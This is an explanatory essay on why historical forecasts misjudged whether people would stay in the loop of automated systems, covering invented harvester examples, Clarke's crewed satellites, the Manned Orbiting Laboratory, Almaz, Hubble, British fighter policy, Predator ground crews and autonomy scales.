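# Why past forecasts misjudged whether humans would stay physically in the loop

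## How can a forecast be right about the machine and wrong about the people?

Forecasts of automation usually contain two predictions. The first is what the machine will be able to do, and by when. The second is whether the people who now do the work will still be there once the machine is in use, and what they will be doing. Engineers, officials and writers have made such forecasts about spacecraft, aircraft, ships, cars and office work since at least the 1940s, and many of them judged the machine fairly well but the people badly. Some early writers expected engineers to live aboard communications satellites, but the satellites have flown without them. Others announced the end of the fighter pilot, but air forces still train them. Robotaxis arrived with nobody in the driving seat, but with remote staff to help the cars.

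A capability forecast is a prediction that a machine will be able to do a given task by a given date. A role forecast is a prediction of where people will be, what they will do and how often, once the machine is in use. Capability forecasts are easy to mistake for role forecasts because "a machine will be able to do this" sounds much like "nobody will have to do it".

In an invented example, an agricultural engineer predicts in 2015 that within ten years a combine harvester will cut a wheat field with no one steering, and that the harvest will then need no people. At the time, a contractor with sixty harvesters employs sixty drivers. Ten years later, the harvesters steer themselves and the drivers are gone. But ten people sit in an office in town, each watching six machines on a screen, and eight mechanics drive from field to field clearing blockages. The engineer was right about what the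 machine could do but failed to predict the eighteen people the harvest still needs.

The forecast could have been wrong by more. The number of people needed at the screens is the number of machines times the number of shifts, divided by the fan-out (how many machines one person can look after at once). Harvesters with no drivers to tire can run all night. If the contractor goes to three shifts with the same steering software, it will need thirty people in the office and twenty-four mechanics in the fields. That makes fifty-four, almost as many as the old workforce, though they bring in far more wheat.

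A role forecast also applies only once the machine is in use. If the harvesters had never been able to steer themselves, the sixty drivers still in their cabs would be evidence against the capability forecast but would not test the role forecast. This matters for historical cases, where people often kept a job simply because the machine did not work.

### Where a person can be

Between the cab and complete absence there are several positions, and the harvester can illustrate each of them.

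| Position | What the person does | With the harvester |
|---|---|---|
| On board (the machine is "crewed") | Rides in the machine or works at the place where it acts | Sits in the cab |
| Teleoperating | Controls the machine continuously from a distance | Steers with a joystick from the office |
| Supervising (supervisory control) | Sets goals, watches and intervenes while the machine handles the moment-to-moment work | Assigns fields and watches six machines |
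| On call (remote assistance) | Answers the machine's requests for help without driving it continuously | Gets an alert when a machine stops at an unmapped ditch |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reads the record of finished work and corrects what comes next | Checks the yield maps the next morning |
| Absent | Gives no input to the run and does not check it | Sees only the receipts for the grain |

One person can fit two entries at once, because "on board" is a place and most of the other entries are tasks. An airline captain watching the autopilot is both on board and supervising.

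The usual distinction between manned and unmanned machines separates the first row from the other five, but the use of unmanned machines can still involve many people. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who spent some twenty-five years working on undersea robots, describes an example in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, several expeditions failed to find the wreck. The one that succeeded used three unmanned, untethered robots to map the seafloor two miles down with sonar. On the ship above, twelve engineers, four for each robot, worked in twelve-hour shifts. While two robots searched, the third spent three hours on deck, where the engineers took off its data, charged its batteries and loaded a new search plan. After five days of seeing rock and mud, the engineers spotted the debris field on the sonar images and reprogrammed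 the robots to go back with cameras.

In *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, Mindell told Guarino that the people who first conceived the Predator, an American military drone, pictured an aircraft so unmanned that it would not need a ground station. The system that went into service took more than 150 people, spread over several continents, to operate. Mindell did not break that figure down, so it cannot be turned into a ratio of people to aircraft.

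### Why "in the loop" is no better

People who find "unmanned" too crude often ask instead whether there is a human in the loop. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), that phrase merges three older uses. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training the system. A machine could eliminate one of these jobs while the others remain.

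*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a clearer distinction. A person is *in* the loop if the process can produce no output without their contribution, and *on* the loop if the machine goes ahead by default and they can prevent, change or override the result. A harvester that waits at the end of each row for someone to press a button stops working when that person goes home, whereas one with only a stop button carries on unwatched. An on-the-loop role can therefore disappear gradually without anyone deciding to abolish it, which makes it harder to forecast and observe. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes what it classes as a delayed form of being on the loop, in which tutors read students' past conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers.

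Even with a precise definition, whether a human is in the loop depends on what the task includes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular decision made with an algorithm, then argue that their own definition misleads. Their example is the lift. If the task is to move the car to the requested floor, no human is in the loop, because lift operators have gone. If the task includes calling the lift and choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. A forecaster who predicted that humans would leave the loop and one who predicted that they would stay could therefore both claim to have been right about the same lift. The definition also doesn't require the person to be useful, so someone who approves every output without reading it still counts.

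### Mindell's questions

Mindell proposes asking where the people are, who they are, what they do and when they do it, instead of asking whether a system is manned or unmanned.

The first question matters because moving a person changes the job even when the work on the screen looks the same. A Predator operator monitors systems and makes decisions much as a pilot does, but without the physical risk, and the politics of sending that operator to war are different too. The second question is about the workforce. Mindell argues that changing the technology changes the whole population of people able to do the work, so the number of jobs may hold steady while people with different training replace those who held them. The third is about how a task changes from handwork to watching a display and then to judgement. The fourth is about the delay between a person's input and its effect. A pilot's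 input takes effect at once, but a command to a spacecraft at Mars may take twenty minutes to arrive, and a craft that lands "automatically" is, on Mindell's account, following instructions that programmers gave months or years before.

If a programmer's work from years ago counts as human involvement, then every machine will always involve people, and the forecast "people will remain" cannot be wrong. Mindell accepts something close to this, writing that "only a rock is truly autonomous", and Crootof and colleagues likewise find humans everywhere in automated systems, from designers to insurers. These descriptions are fair, but they are too broad for scoring forecasts. A workable definition counts the people who prepare, watch, assist or check particular runs of the machine, but not those who designed it. Repair crews are a borderline case, so it is best to count them separately, as with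 the eight mechanics.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known attempt to measure the division of work between person and computer is a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. In paraphrase, the scale runs as follows.

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
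2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
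8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether the person should have a report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone.

The sharpest step is from level 5, where the action goes ahead only if a person approves it, to level 6, where it goes ahead unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux draw the line between being in the loop and on the loop at about the same point.

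The scale remains influential, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats it as the origin of the graded levels that engineers now apply to cars and AI agents. But it leaves out several details that matter for forecasting people's roles. It doesn't specify where the person is, so someone approving actions at level 5 might be inside a submersible or in an office on another continent. It also doesn't specify how many machines that person handles or how often requests for approval come, which could be every second or once a week.

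The scale also gives one number to a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later split the job into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be almost fully automatic at the first two and leave the choice entirely to a person. The number can also change from minute to minute. In a 2015 talk at Google, transcribed by VoiceTube, Mindell explained that Neil Armstrong landed Apollo 11 by moving the computer from a highly automated mode to a less automated one, not by switching it off, as the story has it. Armstrong's right hand controlled the craft's attitude while his left worked a switch for the rate of descent. The engineers had first pictured two buttons, one for going to the Moon and one for coming home, but they ended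 up using a more sophisticated computer to build a less automated spacecraft. A more capable machine therefore need not be higher on the scale.

A high level on such a scale may not describe what people do. The top level of the six-level scale for cars from the engineering society SAE is a vehicle that can drive itself in all conditions. As Crootof and colleagues point out, that level describes what the system can do, and a person may still take the controls, for instance because the law gives the owner a reason to.

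### What to record about each case

Five facts make cases as different as a satellite and an office comparable.

The first is the person's place, at the machine or at some stated distance from it. The second is the task, including who does it and with what training, which covers Mindell's question about which people they are. The third is the frequency of input: continuous, every few minutes, once per mission, or only after the event. The fourth is the number of machines per person, counted separately for someone at a screen (the fan-out) and for the whole staff. In the harvester example, the fan-out is six, but including the mechanics leaves only about 3.3 machines per person on a shift.

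The fifth is authority, or whether a person must approve the machine's actions, can stop them, or can do neither. Formal authority can give a person little control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level step, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how approval of every decision becomes rubber-stamping as the volume grows. Authority therefore has to be read together with frequency and fan-out, because a person who can veto a thousand decisions an hour has very little power in practice.

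In the Air France search, people worked on a ship above the machines, with four people for each machine. Specialists, including the person who led the robots' design, did the planning, servicing and sonar interpretation. They gave input between dives and had full authority over each new search plan, but presumably much less over a robot already on the bottom.

### The directions of error

A forecast of people's roles can be wrong in two ways. People may leave sooner than the forecaster expected, as when a designer provides living quarters for a crew that the machine turns out not to need. Or they may stay longer, doing the same job in the same place well after the forecast said they would be gone. Only a forecast with a date can fail in the second way, since a prediction that pilots will "eventually" disappear sets no deadline to miss.

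In a third outcome, people move from the place the forecaster was looking at to somewhere else, often with a new task and job title, as the harvester contractor's staff did. Such cases invite biased scoring, because an enthusiast can point to the empty cab and a sceptic to the full office. Scoring where people work separately from how many are needed is fairer. The prediction that nobody would be in the fields was then nearly right, since only the mechanics were still there, but the prediction that the harvest would need nobody was wrong.

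Forecasts of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, raise the same problem. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's own coding agent and concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. A forecaster who knows how capable agents will be in two years still has to predict separately how often a person will step in.

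## Why did forecasters expect crews on satellites that flew without them?

Arthur C. Clarke, a young British writer who had worked on military radar, described the communications satellite in Wireless World in 1945, twelve years before anyone launched a satellite. He started from the problem that a television transmitter covered an area only about a hundred miles across, and no chain of relays could carry its signal over an ocean. Clarke pointed out that a body orbiting the Earth at a radius of 42,000 km takes 24 hours to complete a circuit, so above the equator it would stay over the same spot. Three such stations, one for Africa and Europe, one for China and Oceania and one for the Americas, would cover the world.

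Clarke then worked out how much power a station would need. A simple aerial radiating P watts produces a field of 6.85√P/d volts per metre at a distance of d metres. The American standard for FM radio was 50 microvolts per metre, and with d at 42,000 km that requires 94 kW. But a simple aerial sends most of its power into empty space. Reflectors aimed at the Earth would cut the requirement about eightyfold, to 1.2 kW. Clarke thought a fifth of the field strength might be enough if listeners used small dishes. Because power varies with the square of field strength, the transmitter would then need only about 50 watts. For comparison, London's television service had used about 3 kW to reach less than fifty miles.

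Clarke wrote that the station would have living quarters and a crew "relieved and provisioned by a regular rocket service", but he did not estimate the crew's size or describe any work it would do on the transmitters. The passage that introduces the crew describes the station as a laboratory for astronomy, physics and meteorology, and he supposed only afterwards that it might carry radio equipment as well. In the same article he expected radio-controlled rockets, with nobody aboard, to go into orbit within a few years and broadcast scientific data back to Earth, but he did not apply this idea to his relay stations.

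Clarke explained much later that he had assumed the stations would need "teams of engineers on board" because the radar sets he had worked on used vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often failed (Redfern, 2005, *Arthur C. Clarke Still Looking Forward*). He joked that the transistor had been a disaster for spaceflight, since without it shuttles would have to fly every day.

The explanation fits the date, because the transistor did not yet exist in 1945. But Clarke gave it sixty years later, at 87, when Redfern found him somewhat forgetful about the past, and science is the only purpose the article gives when it introduces the crew. Clarke also still saw a need for people in space in 1963, when transistors were about fifteen years old. In a BBC programme that year, which The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* describes, he argued that observatories on the Moon would need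 people. He said satellites costing millions of pounds had failed because "there wasn't a man with a screwdriver" to make a trivial adjustment. If vacuum tubes had been his only reason for expecting a crew, he should have changed his mind by then.

In 1963 he argued more broadly that complicated machines break and somebody has to be there to mend them, and that a person on the spot would also discover new things and think of new observations to make. A few weeks before the broadcast, NASA had launched Syncom 2, the first working satellite in the kind of 24-hour orbit he had described. Its predecessor had failed on the way to that orbit, and NASA had responded by launching a replacement.

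### The Manned Orbiting Laboratory

American military planners also expected spy satellites to need crews. According to The Daily Beast, Brigadier General H. A. Boushey, second in command of Air Force research, told Congress in April 1958 that a 40-inch telescope in a 500-mile orbit could detect objects less than two feet across. But he thought a mechanical device would search badly, because deciding where to look required an operator with "the faculties of suspicion, comparison and reason".

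The Pentagon announced the Air Force's Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) in 1963, and President Johnson approved it in August 1965. Its public purpose was to learn what use military astronauts might be. *History of MOL*, from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, says the classified purpose was to put a crewed surveillance satellite into orbit. NASA's *55 Years Ago* describes a planned series of stations sixty feet long, each with a telescope whose main mirror was 72 inches across. Two-man crews would spend thirty days aboard and return in a modified Gemini capsule.

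Planners justified the crew on the grounds of photographic resolution. They believed a crewed satellite could reach the resolution they wanted, while an uncrewed one probably could not, or not as soon. But Homer (2019), in *Spies in Space*, records that the president's science adviser and the Secretary of the Air Force agreed on 23 August 1965, two days before Johnson announced MOL, to develop an uncrewed version alongside the crewed one. By May 1966, according to The Space Review's *Diamonds and DORIANS*, planners had cut the crewed flights from five to three and added two uncrewed reconnaissance flights, on which eight film-return capsules would replace the cabin and the Gemini. Because the same camera was now also planned to fly without a crew, the programme had to explain why the other flights needed one.

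In January 1966, General Bernard Schriever, MOL's director, asked five officers from the programme to study how to exploit the crew's contribution more completely, which presupposed that the crew had a contribution to make. In their report, the NRO's *The Role of Man in the MOL* (1966), the officers acknowledged that most of their material was expert opinion. They initially thought that improvements in automatic equipment had weakened the case for a crew since the previous August, but concluded that it was as strong as before, or stronger.

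### What the crew was for

Pointing the camera had originally been the main reason for having astronauts. The Space Review's *The measure of a man* explains that the camera would see only a small patch of ground, and that its planners knew the distances between Soviet targets better than they knew where those targets lay relative to the satellite. An astronaut could centre the camera on the first target in a cluster and let the computer find the others. By 1966 the officers conceded that automatic pointing was catching up, but they still had doubts about an instrument for measuring drag. The uncrewed version was to fly at 80 nautical miles instead of 90. The thin air at that height would slow it and change its orbit, and the people the officers consulted did not expect the instrument to be accurate enough.

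The officers had more confidence in the astronauts' choice of targets. A person could see that cloud covered one site and switch to another, tell factory smoke from haze by its colour, or notice an unfamiliar aircraft near an airfield on the target list. The crew could also develop film on board and transmit the most important frames to the ground, losing less than a fifth of the resolution. An uncrewed satellite would have to drop its film in a capsule.

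But their central argument was reliability. They drew a graph of the probability of a successful mission against the number of launches. The curve for crewed flights started high and rose a little, while the curve for uncrewed flights started very low, climbed slowly and levelled off below it. The axes had no figures, and the officers wrote that apparently nobody could supply them. They based the crewed curve on the Mercury and Gemini capsules and on experimental aircraft, where crews had often completed a mission after equipment failed. They argued that a person is "self-healing" and seldom makes the same mistake twice, whereas a machine can work around only the failures its designers foresaw.

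The missing figures are an obvious weakness, but the horizontal axis label may be a worse one. It reads "number of launches", with "time" in brackets, though the two were very different for these programmes. From July 1966 the NRO launched an improved version of GAMBIT, its uncrewed photographic satellite, about every two months, and made changes as it went. Even if the officers drew both curves correctly, the uncrewed satellites moved along theirs with each launch, while MOL stayed at zero because it never launched a crew.

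The officers noticed that inventors were more optimistic than the engineers who had to build the equipment, and that advocates of automation tended to quote the reliability a machine would have once mature rather than on its first flights. They expected the crewed flights to bring the system to maturity, after which an uncrewed version could take over routine photography. Their more ambitious claim was that people would have to be on board to achieve resolution close to the limit set by the atmosphere, about six centimetres.

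Timing probably helped their case. In March 1966 a thruster on Gemini 8 malfunctioned, and the astronauts regained control but had to end the mission early. In June, just after the officers finished their study, Gene Cernan overheated during a spacewalk from Gemini 9 and could not carry out the planned test. If the officers had written a month later, they might have been less sure that people save missions.

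The programme then tried to measure the benefits of a crew, which it had so far only asserted. In the second part of *The measure of a man*, Day describes an October 1967 report that dropped the argument about pointing, presumably because engineers now trusted automatic pointing, and made two new ones. The first was that astronauts would focus the camera by taking test frames at slightly different settings, developing them and picking the sharpest. The second was that they would notice on the first day if something was wrong with the pictures, whereas on an uncrewed flight nobody would know for almost ten days, until the first capsule came down.

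The 1967 report also made a stronger case for having astronauts choose targets. MOL's camera covered a circle 9,000 feet across, and on one pass it could photograph only two or three of the more than sixty possible targets at Baikonur, the Soviet rocket test site. Analysts who reviewed old GAMBIT photographs of the site found a missile in only 9% of 159 pictures of launch pads and open doors in 21% of 77 pictures of silos. A camera working from a fixed list would therefore mostly photograph empty pads and closed silos. The astronauts were to look ahead through spotting telescopes and mark each site as active, inactive or cloudy, and the computer would then choose which to photograph. If they took too long, it would photograph the target already on its list.

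Estimates of how much a crew would help varied with what planners counted. Homer cites a study in which crews photographed 18 to 20% more targets by avoiding cloud, while NASA slides on MOL put the benefit of crew selection at almost three times as many photographs of high-value targets. Neither figure came from a flight, and both estimated how much a crew would improve a system that could work without one. A later NRO summary likewise described the crew's job, when the automatic camera worked properly, as enhancing the quantity and quality of the pictures.

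### Cancellation, and what flew instead

The Nixon administration cancelled MOL on 10 June 1969. The estimated cost had risen from $1.5 billion to about $3 billion, and the first crewed flight had slipped from late 1968 to mid-1972. By 1968 the programme was taking 17% of the Air Force's research and development budget while the Vietnam War and Apollo competed for the same money. The programme's vice director, quoted by Homer, attributed about half of one 27-month delay to underfunding. Kodak, which was building the camera, could not have met the earlier schedule regardless of funding.

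The cancellation is weaker evidence against the crew than it looks. In March 1969, three months before the cancellation, the Pentagon postponed the uncrewed version of MOL but kept four crewed flights. In April Nixon decided to keep MOL and cancel HEXAGON, an uncrewed satellite that photographed large areas at lower resolution. He reversed himself after the director of the CIA and the deputy defence secretary argued that arms control depended on finding and counting weapons, which HEXAGON did better. MOL's camera had a narrow view, and removing the crew would not have widened it. MOL's pilots disagreed about the cause of the cancellation. Lachlan Macleay told Homer that the programme simply ran out of money, while Albert Crews thought the uncrewed satellites had done as well as the astronauts could have, and probably better.

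Uncrewed satellites may have eventually reached the image quality for which MOL's planners had wanted a crew. According to *Diamonds and DORIANS*, better film and other improvements gave GAMBIT a resolution that rivalled MOL's goal of about ten centimetres. KENNEN, a satellite the NRO began developing in 1971, sent its pictures to the ground almost immediately, so nobody had to develop film in orbit or wait for a capsule. By the 1980s it may also have equalled or beaten MOL's planned resolution, though this is The Space Review's inference, because the exact figures remain secret. It is not public whether any uncrewed satellite has come close to the six-centimetre limit. MOL's crews never flew, but its lightweight mirrors contributed to the progress of uncrewed satellites.

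### Almaz

The Soviet Union flew crewed stations of the kind the United States had cancelled. Its Almaz stations, which flew under the cover name Salyut, carried a large camera that designers had not built to work automatically. Five crews set off for two of the stations between 1974 and 1977. Two crews failed to dock, and the other three spent a total of about two and a half months aboard.

The camera worked well enough that analysts could make out the brands of cars and read the advertisements on trucks in pictures of the Brooklyn Bridge. But according to Russian histories recounted in The Space Review, having people in the chain slowed the processing and return of information. The cosmonauts spent much of their time looking after the station and themselves. They also had to be awake whenever the orbit passed over something interesting, at hours that kept changing, and two people could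 not easily work in shifts. Fatigue contributed to the illness that cut one mission from 60 days to 49. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to load film into the return capsules automatically, and weather satellites could warn of cloud, a task that had been one of the main jobs planned for MOL's astronauts.

The Soviet government ended the crewed programme in 1978. Two Almaz stations with radar later flew uncrewed, one for 737 days and the other for 566. The Almaz programme is the only case here in which people did the job in orbit, so it is stronger evidence than the American simulations, but it was a small trial. Several of the planned instruments never flew, the larger ferry craft that would have brought supplies was not ready, and Almaz's chief designer was on very bad terms with the official who oversaw the space programme. Some of the crews' problems came from having too few people aboard,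 which a bigger station could have fixed.

### Apollo and Hubble

Apollo's designers made the opposite mistake. They first pictured a spacecraft with only two buttons, but they built one that Armstrong landed partly by hand. The computer was taking him towards a field of boulders, so he flew on to find clear ground. The commanders of the five later landings also took manual control for the final descent.

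This error concerned what people would do rather than where they would be. Apollo existed to put people on the Moon, so they would have been on board however good the computer was. The astronauts controlled the landing, but that does not prove they needed to. The MOL officers warned in 1966 that NASA gave its astronauts too much say in the design of systems, and pilots with influence over a cockpit will tend to keep a role for themselves in it. Soviet engineers of the period gave much more of the work to automatic controls and often regarded the cosmonaut as the weak link. The two countries had comparable technology but gave their crews different jobs, so neither country's forecasters could have predicted those jobs from the technology alone.

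The best evidence for Clarke's side is the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA launched it in 1990 with a main mirror ground to slightly the wrong shape, which blurred its pictures. In 1993 astronauts fitted optics to correct the fault, and by 2009 shuttle crews had visited five times to repair and upgrade the telescope. Hubble closely matches what Clarke described in 1963, an expensive instrument that needed a person with tools.

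But the astronauts visited Hubble for only a few days at a time. For the rest of those years, controllers and astronomers used the telescope from the ground. Hubble was also unusually easy to repair, because its designers had planned for visits and put it in an orbit the shuttle could reach. Clarke's relay stations would have been far beyond the shuttle's range. The Space Review calls Hubble's servicing an exception to the rule and notes that scientists have done very well with probes that nobody could repair. So Hubble supports a forecast of occasional visits to a few valuable machines, but not a forecast of resident engineers.

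### Reasoning from the weakest part

The forecasters who wrongly expected crews each imagined a machine that did not yet exist, found the part where current technology was weakest, and added a person to make up for it. For Clarke, at least as he remembered it, that part was the vacuum tube. Boushey doubted that a device could decide where to look. MOL's planners first justified a crew by the need for accurate pointing. When pointing improved, they cited reliability on early flights, then focusing and the choice of targets. *Diamonds and DORIANS* gives much the same explanation for both military programmes: when they began, space electronics were unreliable, and people in both countries believed that a crew would make a mission more likely to succeed.

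The MOL papers are the best evidence for this account because officials wrote them at the time, and the reason they gave for having a crew changed from paper to paper as the equipment improved. Clarke's case is weaker evidence because it depends on his memory. Changing the argument was not always a sign of bad faith. The 1967 case for having a crew choose targets rested on counts of real photographs and was better than the earlier case for having a crew do the pointing.

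Forecasters who expected a crew because some part of a machine was weak were assuming that the part would still be weak when the machine flew. That assumption becomes less safe the longer the machine takes to build. Clarke thought atomic-powered rockets might arrive within twenty years, yet by his own later account he expected the electronics they carried to go on failing as they had in 1945. MOL's planners had less excuse, because they could see that uncrewed reconnaissance satellites were getting a major upgrade every two or three years, while seven years would have passed between their own programme's approval and its first crewed flight.

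There were usually other remedies besides a person on the spot, but a forecaster who expected crews also had to assume there were none. When the NRO commissioned a study of a wholly uncrewed alternative to MOL, it asked the contractors to duplicate nearly everything in the vehicle that carried the camera, so that a spare could take over if a part failed. NASA replaced a lost Syncom with another, which can cost less than keeping an engineer in orbit. Clarke's second reason for sending people was that they would notice new things, but the scientists who direct Mars rovers from Earth have shown that people can do this without being there.

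Hubble met both conditions. Its weakest part, a mirror already in orbit, was not going to improve, and sending people to it was the most practical remedy. Reasoning from the weakest part can work for a machine that already exists, but Clarke and the MOL planners applied it to machines that were still years away.

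## Why do aircraft still have pilots?

Britain's 1957 Defence White Paper, a government policy statement by the defence minister Duncan Sandys, made a narrower forecast than its reputation for having abolished manned military aircraft suggests. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *The 1957 Defence White Paper Cancelled Projects*, Sandys wrote that ground-to-air missiles would "in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command", the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that defended Britain. The RAF was therefore "unlikely to have a requirement" for anything beyond the supersonic P1, which became the Lightning, and work on more advanced fighters would stop.

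Sandys told the House of Commons on 16 April that the change "will not happen overnight" and that manned aircraft would still have a wide variety of roles, according to Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through*. Three weeks later the Air Secretary, George Ward, told MPs that the RAF would want aircrew "for as far ahead as we can see", according to Hansard (1957), the record of Parliament.

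Sandys argued mainly that fighters could not protect Britain from nuclear attack, rather than that a missile could do a fighter pilot's job. An official report of 1955 had estimated that ten hydrogen bombs could cause 12 million civilian casualties in Britain, so a defence that let even a few bombers through would be nearly useless. Fighters could do nothing against ballistic missiles. Sandys concluded that Britain should deter an attack instead, and that fighters need only protect the bombers that would retaliate. He was also not a disinterested forecaster, because the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had instructed him to save £100 million.

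### What happened to the 1957 forecast

Sandys was right that missiles would take over the delivery of nuclear weapons. In 1969 the RAF handed the nuclear deterrent to the Royal Navy's Polaris missiles, though these still needed submarine crews. Ground-to-air missiles did much less than he expected. Jordan records in *Invented and Predicted Futures* that Bloodhound, the missile that was to defend the bomber bases, equipped six squadrons at its peak in the late 1960s. Only two formed in Britain, and one of those moved to Cyprus in 1967. Fighters, meanwhile, acquired guided missiles, which made their pilots more effective rather than redundant.

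The new policy ended the SR.177, a fighter with both a jet and a rocket engine, and the requirement for a large long-range interceptor. It also ended the prospects of the Hawker P.1121, which the government had never ordered. But the Royal Aeronautical Society points out that writers often blame the White Paper for three cancellations that came earlier, between 1953 and 1956. Airminded lists the Avro 720 among the projects the White Paper ended, while the Society dates its cancellation to April 1955.

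According to Jordan, the government began to doubt its analysis within months. In November 1957, Sandys nevertheless refused to issue a revised White Paper and told MPs that recent events had "strikingly confirmed" its basis (Hansard, 1957). But the missiles were years from doing what he had hoped, and in 1961 the Air Secretary's annual memorandum still described the threat as "mainly from manned bombers", a judgement that Sandys's successor defended (Hansard, 1961).

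Fighters also had uses that Sandys had left out of his argument. Macmillan wanted to be able to intervene overseas, and fighters could go with the troops. The Americans expected credible defences around the early-warning radar they wanted to build in Britain. A fighter can also fly alongside an unknown aircraft and identify it, whereas the only choice with a ground-to-air missile is whether to fire it.

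The Air Ministry asked for up to twenty fighter squadrons, the Treasury and Ministry of Defence proposed four, and they settled on ten in 1962. The forecast that the RAF would need nothing beyond the P1 held for twelve years, until squadrons of American-built Phantoms, which carried more missiles than the Lightning, began joining Britain's air defences in late 1969.

It was more accurate about the size of the fighter force, which did shrink a great deal. But that is weak evidence of foresight, because Sandys was the minister who made the cuts.

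### The last crewed fighter

In April 2015 the US Navy Secretary, Ray Mabus, said that the F-35 "should be", and "almost certainly" would be, the last crewed strike fighter the Navy would ever buy or fly. Navy Times' *SECNAV* (2015) linked the remark to the F-35C, the aircraft-carrier version. Mabus was setting out a policy as well as predicting, since "should be" describes what he wanted, and Fox News' *Navy secretary says future Navy fighter planes will be unmanned* reports that he was about to create a Navy office for unmanned systems. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argued in Forbes' *Will The F-35 Be The Last Manned Fighter Jet?* (2015) that Mabus would probably prove right because "physics, physiology, and fiscal facts" were on his side.

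Eleven years later the Navy ordered another crewed strike fighter. On 29 September 2026 it awarded Boeing more than $20 billion to develop the F/A-XX, which is to begin replacing older carrier aircraft in the 2030s. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted as *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026), classed the aircraft as a strike fighter, the category Mabus had used. His forecast is failing so far, but the contract covers development and test aircraft, so a later cancellation could still prove him partly right.

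In April 2025, Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, then head of the Navy's air warfare division, made a similar prediction about the new F/A-XX, saying it "could be" the Navy's last manned fighter (Losey, 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy’s F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*). He was speaking at the same annual conference where Mabus had spoken ten years before, but his "could be" is much harder to refute than Mabus's "almost certainly".

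In forecasts from 1957, 2015 and 2025, the last crewed fighter was the one just arriving or the next one due. The length of fighter programmes probably explains some of this. A navy that needs to replace its aircraft in the 2030s has to choose a design in the 2020s, when it may not yet trust an uncrewed aircraft with the whole job. If it chooses a crewed design, it will have pilots for as long as that aircraft serves. MOL's planners also committed to a crew years before the planned launch, but the programme was cancelled before the crew could fly.

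Armed forces are nevertheless buying uncrewed combat aircraft in quantity. In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded its first production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that can fly with crewed fighters (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By September it wanted at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, and *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reports that it expects them to fly many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) notes that the target was an increase on recent plans, and that the Air Force wanted another 500 drones to succeed its MQ-9 Reapers.

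The Air Force gave Boeing the contract for a new crewed fighter, the F-47, in March 2025. The Navy's F/A-XX will be able to control uncrewed aircraft in flight, which would make its pilot partly a supervisor. Donnelly expected the crew to be more "on the loop" than in it. A forecast that uncrewed aircraft would do a growing share of combat flying therefore looks sound, even though predictions of "the last crewed fighter" keep failing. That share can rise for decades before crewed fighters disappear.

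### The Predator's ground crew

The Predator carried no pilot on board but still needed one to fly it. The pilot and a sensor operator worked from a ground station, often on another continent, and controlled the aircraft through a satellite link. Because the link delayed their commands, a second crew near the runway usually handled take-off and landing.

The staff of more than 150 that Mindell described to Guarino ran one combat air patrol, according to *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, an extract from his book. A patrol has four aircraft, which together can keep one over a target around the clock. That makes about 38 people per aircraft, or 150 for each aircraft over a target at any moment. Keeping two people at the controls in eight-hour shifts takes only six people a day, before allowing for leave, so most of the 150 must have been doing something other than flying.

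According to Air Force Reserve Command, airmen from more than thirty career fields supported the patrols, including mechanics, intelligence staff and weather forecasters. The command gave the total for sixty patrols only as "thousands", but Mindell's figure would imply at least 9,000. Mindell found that by 2009 the Predator took up nearly 4% of Air Force personnel and more than 9% of Air Force pilots. In 2012 the service gave initial training to more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots combined.

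Mindell gives no matching count of the mechanics and intelligence staff who support a crewed aircraft, so the figure of 150 does not show that a drone needs more people. Part of the drone's workforce was also doing a new job, since no fighter pilot could circle over one house for a day and a night. Running drones for longer created more work for people elsewhere, as it did with the harvesters that ran all night.

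Commanders wanted so many drone patrols that the Air Force ran short of crews. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sixty Five CAPs for 55*, Air Force leader Spencer said that drone crews were flying three times as many hours as pilots of crewed aircraft and were leaving faster than the service could train replacements. A forecaster in the early 1990s who expected unmanned aircraft to cause a surplus of military pilots would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

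### What the troops on the ground preferred

Some of the people who depend on aircraft want a pilot on board. The political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 American soldiers and airmen who directed air strikes from the ground or helped do so, asking which kind of aircraft they would want in various situations. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the respondents trusted crewed aircraft more when troops were under fire.

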